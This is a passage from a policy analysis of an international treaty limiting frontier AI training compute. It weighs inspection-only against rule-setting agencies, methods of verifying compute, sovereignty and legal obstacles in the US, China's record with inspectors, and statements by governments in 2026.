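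Even if Martin and Kelly are right about restraint today, a country might judge the bargain differently after the agency changed a limit. For example, China might accept a limit that let it catch up within two years, but leave if a new limit meant catching up would take five. A rule-setting treaty therefore has to remain worth keeping at every limit the council might choose, while an inspection-only treaty only has to be worth keeping at the limits its parties ratified.

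### From inspection to rule-setting

The table runs from designs in which governments keep control of the rules to designs in which an international body can change them.

| Design | Who decides the rules | Who can change them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Governments, by bargaining | The same governments, with no fixed procedure | American and Chinese auditors, helped by open research |
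| Belfield's agency | National regulators, with standards from AI summits | Governments, unless the agency gains the power to revise standards | The agency |
| Conditional treaty | The treaty sets the threshold | Safety institutes can pause individual projects | Auditors under the safety institutes |
| Governance organisation in Trager | The organisation, through standards | The organisation, but how far this binds states is open | Possibly the organisation |
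| Certification of jurisdictions | The organisation, through standards | The organisation, with trade penalties for states that decline | The organisation |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | The treaty sets the first thresholds | The Council by consensus, or the Director-General alone for thirty days | The United States and China, alongside the technical body |

This order is rough. Plan A's place in it could change a lot if the Consortium adopted a voting rule. Scher and colleagues' treaty is at the rule-setting end for most of the world, but it would be close to the inspection-only end if the table covered only the United States and China.

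Nobody in this group proposes the simplest inspection-only allowance, in which a treaty fixes both the starting limit and the yearly factor and an agency only counts. Nor does anyone propose the opposite extreme, in which a council could reset the factor by majority vote over the objection of the United States or China. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore wants the decision made by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. If states agreed to be bound by such an assembly, they would give up more control than under any design in the table. If they treated its conclusions as advice, they would still need one of the other procedures to set the number.

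## What states would have to give up under each mandate

Under an inspection-only mandate, states would give up some secrecy, because inspectors need access to data centres and to records of what the chips in them did. This loss is harder to notice than handing over a decision, as a government would if it let a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI. Under a rule-setting mandate, a state would give up control over its own future limit, and perhaps a lead over its rivals. Inspection is the smaller sacrifice in many designs, but not all.

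### Delegation to officials and pooling among governments

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, use the word delegation whenever two or more states authorise an international body to decide something or to act. The body can be a staff of officials, a court, a council of some members or a meeting of all of them. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, use delegation only for grants of authority to independent bodies such as a secretariat, and use pooling for cases where member governments decide together. Pooling is one form of delegation under Bradley and Kelley's definition. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, note that scholars often confuse the two.

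Officials with delegated powers may pursue aims of their own, while in a pooled body other governments may outvote a state on something it cares about. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling for 2010 and found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization came in the top tenth for pooling, but its staff of about 300 mainly do secretarial work for committees of governments. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take members to court, but the members have kept their vetoes. So the parties to a compute treaty could hire powerful inspectors and keep every decision about the yearly factor g to themselves.

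Even an inspection-only agency can require states to pool some sovereignty. If its board votes on whether a state has broken the treaty, as the IAEA's does, other governments can outvote that state.

Hooghe and Marks also found that states delegate more to organisations that cover many subjects, but pool less in them. Their explanation is that a wide remit affects more of domestic politics, so a lost vote is more likely to hurt a government at home. A compute limit is formally a narrow subject, but if AI comes to matter to most industries and to the armed forces, governments will probably guard their vetoes as closely as they do in organisations with a wide remit.

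### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors first have to know what chips a country has. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to a nuclear plant's inventory would be a confidential report from each data centre listing its chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. That is fair for now, but states that agreed on a compute limit could create such a body in the same treaty.

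She rates a public database of company announcements, patents, research papers and shipping records much higher, because anyone could build one without permission. The IAEA's own system gathers new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. For AI, such a database might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it couldn't show how many operations the chips had performed.

Proving that no other chips exist is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), point out that the supply of chips is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less computing can be done elsewhere. Suppose a country has a million H100-class chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the limit on a training run is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors account for 99% of the chips, the missing 10,000 would need about 19 months at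 full speed to reach the limit. At 95%, the missing 50,000 would need less than four months. Any chips made in secret would add to the number missing.

Inspectors then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Power use shows how hard the chips are working, and the traffic between them partly indicates whether they are training a model or answering customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, suggests fitting existing data centres with power meters and traffic monitors that detect tampering. But these devices cannot show what the chips are computing, and Harack and colleagues warn that jobs are hard to classify reliably from usage data even when nobody is hiding anything.

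For a count of training compute, inspectors would therefore need workload records, meaning the code, the data and saved copies of the model as training proceeds. One way to check these without reading them all has four steps:

1. As a job runs, equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment to its data. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
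2. Inspectors later choose some of the committed records at random.
3. The developer supplies the underlying data to a secure facility, where software checks that they match the commitments.
4. The facility reruns those pieces of the job and compares the results.

If a developer had falsified one record in a hundred and the facility reran 300, the chance of hitting at least one false record would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Honest reruns can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so somebody would have to set a tolerance. The test covers only chips that inspectors know about.

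### Which methods exist

Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing, but that governments could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could spread a training run over many sites with little loss, algorithms would improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

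Confidential computing, a feature of some of the latest chips, keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while letting the chip certify which code it ran. It is available now, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts it would withstand every attack by a state. The other main option is to design better features into new chips, which would take years and might require help from Nvidia and Huawei. The two sides would also have trouble trusting these chips, because nobody can fully examine a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

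The other route puts the checking equipment outside the AI chip, such as in the cables and switches between machines. This equipment can use older, simpler chips that rival governments could inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues thought that engineers might design and deploy some of it within months, but did not know how difficult or costly it would be at scale. Both routes also need a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by the parties, where the reruns can take place without either side seeing the other's data. Harack and colleagues listed a realistic plan for such a centre as research still to be done.

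The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". By the summer of 2026, engineers were testing parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes samples of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks that a government-funded team tries to fool. That team controls the tests and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo builds this kind of hardware, so it has a commercial interest in optimism, and testing a few racks is much easier than verifying a country's whole stock of chips.

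A treaty signed soon would have to rely more on people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human audits and whistleblower protection alongside the technical methods. It also describes a simple reporting scheme, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before supplying a developer. Developers could evade the scheme by renting in a country outside it, and it would do little about those that owned their data centres. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up checks based on interviews and staff access fairly quickly, but would not base an agreement on those checks alone.

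### What could leak

Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, because the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. A rival can use a list of data centres to target missiles or cyberattacks. An exact chip count could expose a government that had been bluffing about its strength.

States have resisted inspections before, partly because inspections could expose secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. He had some reason to fear this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, in part because checking compliance would have meant looking into the biotechnology industry's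 trade secrets.

AI developers' most valuable secrets are also easier to steal than a centrifuge. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a rival that learned a year's worth of another laboratory's methods would gain as much as it would from a sixfold increase in the agency's compute limit. A rival that stole the trained model would avoid the whole training run. The technical proposals are therefore designed to keep human inspectors from reading code and to let software report only whether a run complied.

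The usual compromise for in-person inspections is managed access, which lets the host hide what inspectors don't need to see. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (a visit that one member demands because it suspects another), the host may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. In a data centre, inspectors might count and seal the racks with the screens off.

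Military sites would need more elaborate arrangements. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers. Inspectors would examine a container and install monitors, and the army could then move it to a secret location while the monitors kept reporting. This might protect the location, but the army would have to trust that monitors approved by a foreign government were not also transmitting their position.

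### Losing control of the limit and the lead

Under a rule-setting mandate, a government agrees to follow limits before the agency has set them. How much it gives up depends on how advanced its AI developers are.

Suppose an American developer trains at the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a Chinese developer trains at 10²⁶. Without a treaty, if both grew fivefold a year, the Chinese developer would stay one year behind. If the treaty instead let the limit grow by a factor of g = 2 each year, the Chinese developer could catch up in about 21 months. If the council cut g to 1 at the outset, it could catch up in 12. Even a cut made purely for safety would therefore end the American lead nine months sooner. Because a lower g would help the Chinese developer catch up, Washington would suspect any Chinese vote to lower it, and Beijing would suspect any American vote to raise it.

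The calculation does not account for algorithms. A treaty that divided total research compute could have the opposite effect, since each country's share might keep countries in their current positions. In either case, companies order chips and power years before they use them, so a surprise cut could leave them with data centres built for training runs that are no longer legal.

Bradley and Kelley expect states to lose the most autonomy when a body can make binding rules without each state's ratification, or when a court's rulings take direct effect in national law. They add that physical intrusion by inspectors also reduces autonomy, and that delegation is a particularly large sacrifice on matters of national security. How much a state gives up also depends on what it would otherwise have done. They point out that the IAEA's rules might restrict Iran and the Dominican Republic equally on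 paper, but that Iran would give up far more, because the Dominican Republic had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. Most governments would likewise give up almost nothing for years under a compute limit.

### Whether inspection is the smaller sacrifice

If two treaties are otherwise the same, adding a power to change the limit can only increase what states give up. But real treaties also differ in how far inspectors may go and how easily a state can decline a new rule, and these differences can matter more than which mandate the agency has.

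| Arrangement | Access inside the country | Control of the future limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, inspection of declared civilian sites | Moderate | The state keeps it |
| Fixed schedule, inspection of military sites too | Very high | The state keeps it |
| Council sets the limit, states may opt out, auditors examine only the national regulator | Low | The state mostly keeps it, but others may retaliate |
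| Council sets the limit with no opt-out, inspection of all sites | Very high | The state gives it up |

Under an ICAO-style standard, a government adopts a rule or gives notice that it will not. The United States or China could well find this easier to accept than letting a foreign inspector into a military data centre, even if the inspector had no say over the rules. A country with no large data centres would find rule-setting harder to accept, because inspectors would have nothing to visit there, while a rule-setting council could restrict an industry the country hoped to build later.

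A rule-setting mandate that lets states decline a compute limit would ask them to give up little, but it would probably not restrain anyone. If states want a limit that works, they will have to accept intrusive inspections under either mandate. Rule-setting would then require them to give up more than inspection alone, because the agency could also change the limit.

### When the number changes in American law

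To join either kind of treaty, the United States would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which could be hard to get. In 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, but the next president can also drop that commitment without the Senate.

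When the Senate and Congress voted on an inspection-only treaty, they would know its limits for every future year. A rule-setter would make decisions after the vote, which raises a question that arose in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had adjusted the treaty so that developed countries would stop producing and using the pesticide by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

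In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production, and the rest was to come from stocks. The parties also said that governments should take available stocks into account when authorising use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it believed the EPA should have authorised less new production given the large existing stocks.

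The D.C. Circuit never decided whether the EPA had followed the decisions made by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, because it held that those decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. If they were, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The court preferred to read the Protocol as creating "an ongoing international political commitment". The judges thought that if the United States made a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would call that limit American law.

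*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argued that the case had implications far beyond ozone. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Medellín v. Texas*, holding that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts without an act of Congress. If a president agreed to a lower compute limit at an international meeting, American courts might therefore refuse to enforce it against a developer.

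But the 2006 ruling is narrow. It dealt with "decisions" about exemptions, which both sides agreed were not "adjustments", the changes to the Protocol's schedules that bind every party. In the Clean Air Act, Congress had defined the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, and the judges did not strike this down. They said only that side agreements lacked force "without congressional action". They also avoided the constitutional question, which they called a matter of significant debate. One judge wrote separately to stress how limited the holding was.

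Under a compute treaty, Congress could pass a law that ties the American limit to whatever number the agency adopts. Its treatment of methyl bromide suggests it might be more cautious. For that chemical, it told the EPA to follow the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter, so a later tightening would have required a new law to take effect.

The constitution also requires Congress to give anyone to whom it delegates power an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that courts apply leniently to American agencies. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy whose size depends partly on a private company's calculations, because a government commission kept the final decision. A compute law modelled on this would let the international agency propose a number and an American regulator adopt it. Such a law would be fairly safe in court, but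 the regulator would have to be free to refuse the number, which would worry China.

The United States has accepted some changes of this kind. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in 2020 without a Senate vote. But the United States had helped propose that change, and it passed by consensus. A cut in the compute limit that American companies opposed would be much harder for the United States to accept.

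### When inspectors reach an American site

Most AI data centres in the United States belong to private companies, and the Fourth Amendment protects private property from unreasonable searches. The same protection covers private chemical sites, so the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires the government to ask a site's owner for consent to an inspection. The owner may withhold it "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant, which a judge issues promptly if the site falls under the treaty and the inspectors chose it by the treaty's rules.

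If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. That could be a serious problem for a compute treaty, because the evidence for a secret training run might be an unexplained power load or a foreign intelligence report, and a judge could find either too weak.

Several of the law's other provisions would fit AI badly. It bars inspectors from seeing research data unless the Convention requires it, but a compute inspector would mostly want research data. It also bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, so sending American training records to a neutral data centre abroad would require an exception. For many plants, the government can obtain a warrant only if routine inspections nationwide stay within 20 a year. That might be enough to catch a chemical factory making the wrong product,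 but counting computing operations requires constant monitoring.

Congress also gave companies remedies for leaks. An owner can sue the US government if an inspector discloses trade secrets, and once the owner has shown a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The president must impose sanctions for at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly helped leak trade secrets. A frontier model can cost billions of dollars to develop, so compensation for a single leak might exceed the inspectorate's whole budget, and it would not make the leaked information secret again.

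The broadest protection is the president's right to refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to U.S. national security interests. This provision remains in the U.S. Code, although the Convention gives its members no such general right. The United States has a similar exception to the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's agreement on wider access, which took effect in the United States in 2009. The exception covers activities of direct national security significance and the places and information connected to them, and the United States decides for itself what qualifies.

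Washington gave up little by making those exceptions. It had declared its chemical weapons for destruction, and the IAEA was never going to stop it from having nuclear ones. But under a compute treaty, a forbidden training run would be most likely to happen at the excluded sites. If the United States kept the same right of refusal, China would surely demand it too, and each would then rely on spies to watch the other's military data centres.

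### China's record with inspectors

China's behaviour under other treaties is only indirect evidence of how it would treat inspectors in data centres, but it has been less hostile to inspection than many people expect. It has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposes the same duties on every member. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though its version mostly covers its nuclear dealings with other countries.

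China has resisted inspections that rivals could easily start. In the 1996 negotiations on the nuclear test ban, it objected to letting foreign intelligence trigger inspections and wanted a large majority to approve each one. Under the compromise, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for an inspection. China has also stayed out of nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia. It usually argues that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and Chinese strategists add that openness is more dangerous for the weaker side.

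That argument would also apply to AI. If the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, an exact count would reveal China's weakness, and a map of China's data centres would help an attacker more than a map of American ones would help China. Chatham House's judgement that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes fits this record. Beijing might find it easier to accept equal duties, a high bar for challenge inspections, and monitoring equipment it had helped design. American negotiators would probably ask for much the same protection for their own military sites.

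### Vetoes, exits and punishment

States rarely give up as much as a treaty's main articles suggest, because they keep ways to block or escape decisions. A veto is the most complete protection. The United States has an effective veto over some amendments to the International Monetary Fund's rules, because they need 85% of the votes and it holds about 16%. Opt-outs, managed access and national security exceptions protect a state from particular demands. Governments can also withhold money from an agency they dislike. These protections make it easier for a state to join, but they also give its rivals a reason to doubt that it will comply.

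States can withdraw as a last resort, and Bradley and Kelley observe that this is easiest when a commitment is not tied to others. In 2005, after losing cases at the International Court of Justice, the United States withdrew from the protocol that let the court hear disputes about consular rights, but it stayed in the main treaty. A compute treaty that also governed the supply of chips would be harder to leave.

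Existing treaties typically set a notice period of three months to a year for withdrawal. This would give other governments some warning, but little safety afterwards. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran a year away from the material for one bomb. By contrast, a country with a million H100-class chips would still own them on the day it left, and could use them to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six days at full speed. Leaving might take longer if the treaty had placed an essential part of the system, such as the equipment that licenses large runs, in a neutral country, but some governments might refuse to join for that reason.

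Neither mandate includes the power to punish a state that stays in the agreement and violates it. An agency can issue a finding, but governments control the trade, money and military force needed to punish a violator, and they have almost never let international officials decide when to use them. Treaties therefore tend to refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. The United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves, because the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain applies when the Council recommends how to settle the dispute, but not when it votes on sanctions.

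The Iran deal included a way round the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. When Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they rejected the result and refused to apply the sanctions.

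A compute treaty could attach a similar automatic penalty to an inspector's finding, such as a halt to chip exports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan could in principle cut off American developers, but it depends on the United States for its defence. A halt would threaten China less if export controls already kept the best chips from reaching it.

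The remaining penalty is for the other side to stop complying too. The law of treaties allows this after some serious breaches, and in practice a state can do it without anyone's permission. It would deter a government that feared an unrestricted race more than it wanted to win one, but it would not punish a government that expected to win.

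## What governments have said they would accept

Neither the United States nor China has offered to negotiate a limit on training compute, so neither has had to say whether an agency could inspect for compliance with that limit or change it. Their public statements in 2026 were about AI governance in general. American officials ruled out any new global body, whatever its mandate. Chinese officials welcomed international rules but did not mention inspectors. Governments often drop such positions once negotiations start, so their conduct under earlier treaties is at least as good a guide to what they would accept.

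### The Security Council briefing

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. An international inspectorate would be such a structure, even if it could not change any rules. His rejection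 of a pause weakens the case for an inspection-only agency even more, because inspectors need a limit to check.

American officials had taken this position for over a year. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* paraphrases Kratsios as telling the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. He asked governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi Jinping's.

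China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, asked for a larger say for developing countries, and called for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also said states should coordinate their rules and technical standards, and improve how they regulate AI and respond to emergencies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

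But Fu did not offer to let anyone outvote China. A framework that needs broad consensus would presumably not let a majority cut China's compute limit. He also insisted that each country may choose its own AI technology, and he attacked exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides, probably meaning groups like Pax Silica. In December 2024 he had told the Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily, 2024). So the two governments disagree about whether there should be a global framework, but they are closer on who controls a state's own limit than the exchange in the Council suggested.

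Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. Fu told the Council that it now existed in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, called it an open platform and invited more countries to join. He did not claim that it could inspect its members or bind them. Such a body might help governments agree on standards or share technology. It would be poorly suited to administering a compute limit unless the United States joined, which is hard to imagine under the policy Kratsios described.

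Britain and France wanted more international regulation. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. Neither explained who would revise the standards, a choice that would determine whether an agency could set rules or only inspect.

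The clearest request for an inspection power came from a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). An inspection-only agency does this kind of verification, checking commitments that states have already made. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and fast incident reporting, which would need less access to a laboratory than verification would.

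### A channel for reporting incidents

Two days after the briefing, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a much more limited arrangement, with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that it ended without a formal agreement on AI.

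Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the proposed U.S.-China notification mechanism as more transparency between the world's top two AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Inspection has the same aim, but a reporting channel gives neither side a way to check the other. Each government decides what counts as an incident and whether to report it.

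There is a nuclear precedent for starting this way. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and only five months later governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They agreed easily because the convention required little of them. States must report accidents that could affect other countries, but nobody gained a new right to inspect a reactor.

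In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Exchanging testing methods would not require either government to admit the other's testers. It could still help with a later treaty, since the two governments would have to agree on how to measure a model before they could limit one.

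After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions but would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from a missile whether a person or a program chose its target. Both governments will evidently make promises about AI that neither can check, but they have not yet made one that would be worthless without verification, such as a compute limit.

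### Guterres, Grossi and the word "oversight"

On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight. He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These requests suggest a role for inspection, but he did not propose a limit on AI development or a body that could set one. His term ends on 31 December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

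Participants in Barbados also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. These pools need not conflict with a compute limit at first. A pool of 1,000 H100-class chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, roughly a sixteenth of a limit of 5 × 10²⁶. But if an agency cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep up with better algorithms, the limit would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three years, and the same pool could reach it in about seven months. Countries that would lose nothing under the first year's limit therefore have a good reason to care who can change it.

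A candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general has proposed regulating AI much as the world regulates nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The comparison leaves open whether an AI agency would set rules or only inspect. An agency modeled on the IAEA would have no power over the limits on AI, and a copy of the whole nuclear system, including its exemption for the great powers, would leave the two leading AI powers almost unrestricted.

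Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and is Argentina's nominee for Secretary-General, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) in July that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone pretend to manage it all together. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

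RIA Novosti overstated Grossi's position when its headline described him as opposed to global control of AI. His objection is strong against an agency that would regulate the whole field, but weaker against a compute limit, because an inspector can count operations without understanding everything a model does. Disputes over the counting rule would still bring back some of the complexity. Minimum guarantees would achieve little unless somebody checked compliance, which is the kind of work his own agency, the IAEA, does.

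The table shows how far each position would allow either mandate.

| Speaker | Inspecting limits that states have agreed | Changing limits without fresh consent |
|---|---|---|
| Kratsios, United States | Rejected, as part of any new global structure | Rejected |
| Fu, China | Not mentioned | Unlikely, given the call for broad consensus |
| Miliband, Britain | Not mentioned | Possible, if a global body could revise the standards |
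| Guterres, UN | Favoured, as independent oversight | Left open |
| Grossi, IAEA | Possible, to support minimum guarantees | Doubted |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Favoured, to verify commitments | Left open |

### Limits that Washington might set at home

The Trump administration objects to foreign limits on AI but has imposed restrictions of its own. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Trump has nevertheless argued that the country needs no new regulations specific to AI, while China already has rules on algorithms and training data, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

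Others in the United States want the government to prepare for a slowdown. In July's Pacing the Frontier letter, laboratory employees asked the government to help build the tools for one. Reliable ways to verify what a rival is doing would be among the most useful tools, and a government could develop them without first deciding which mandate an agency should have.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could do much of the work a treaty's inspectors would need done, and American officials would already have authority to enforce a limit. But the limits would apply to capabilities rather than compute, so the government would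 still need a counting rule for a treaty like the one in this example. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and frontier training compute would grow about elevenfold in that time if its recent trend continued.

A law like this would make it easier for the United States to carry out an inspection-only treaty, but it might not make the country more willing to accept one. Members of Congress who trust an American regulator to slow American companies may not trust a foreign one. Some members might also see less need for a treaty if the government could slow American companies without it, even though China would remain free to race.

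### The United States and bodies that make rules

The best recent test of American attitudes to rule-setting is the International Health Regulations, the main agreement on detecting and reporting disease outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, in which every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a vote, can amend them by tacit acceptance: an amendment binds each state that does not reject it or enter a reservation before a deadline.

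In June 2024 the Assembly agreed by consensus on amendments that created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority to carry out the Regulations. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Although it was already leaving the WHO, the amendments would have bound it if it had not rejected them, because a country can remain a party to the Regulations after it leaves the organisation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected that the amendments were vague and threatened American sovereignty. Kennedy's department said they would let the WHO order lockdowns, but the WHO's recommendations to states under the Regulations are not binding.

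That mistake matters for an AI agency because a government's opponents at home can attack a treaty for powers it does not contain. Careful drafting of an inspection-only mandate would help more in court than in an election campaign, where opponents might still claim that foreigners would decide how much AI America could have.

The United States had also helped start the reform it rejected. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed changes to the Regulations, and the Assembly adopted one that cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10. Three years later, a different administration rejected the reform within that shorter period. If the United States signed a rule-setting treaty, a new administration could likewise change the country's position after any presidential election.

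The United States has objected to what it saw as rule-making by an international body that had no formal power to make rules. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade cases and was supposed to apply the agreements as governments had written them. American officials under presidents of both parties complained that its rulings created obligations the United States had never agreed to. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges until the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals, in December 2019. An AI inspectorate that had to rule on whether a new training method counted toward the limit would invite the same complaint.

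The American withdrawals of 2026 fit the theory less well. The departure from the WHO took effect on 22 January. Two weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the government to leave 66 other international organisations and agreements, 31 of them connected to the UN. Most of the bodies on the list cannot make binding rules, which is not what we would expect if the objection were to rule-setting. They include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes scientific assessments, and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The list omitted the IAEA. It also omitted ICAO, the IMO and the Montreal Protocol, all three of which set rules.

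The administration seems to have chosen which bodies to leave mainly by subject, withdrawing from those that worked on climate, development and other causes it disliked. That hurts the prospects of either kind of AI agency as long as the White House sees AI safety as such a cause. It also makes the withdrawals poor evidence that the United States would accept an inspector and refuse a rule-setter.

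### Would the great powers accept inspection alone?

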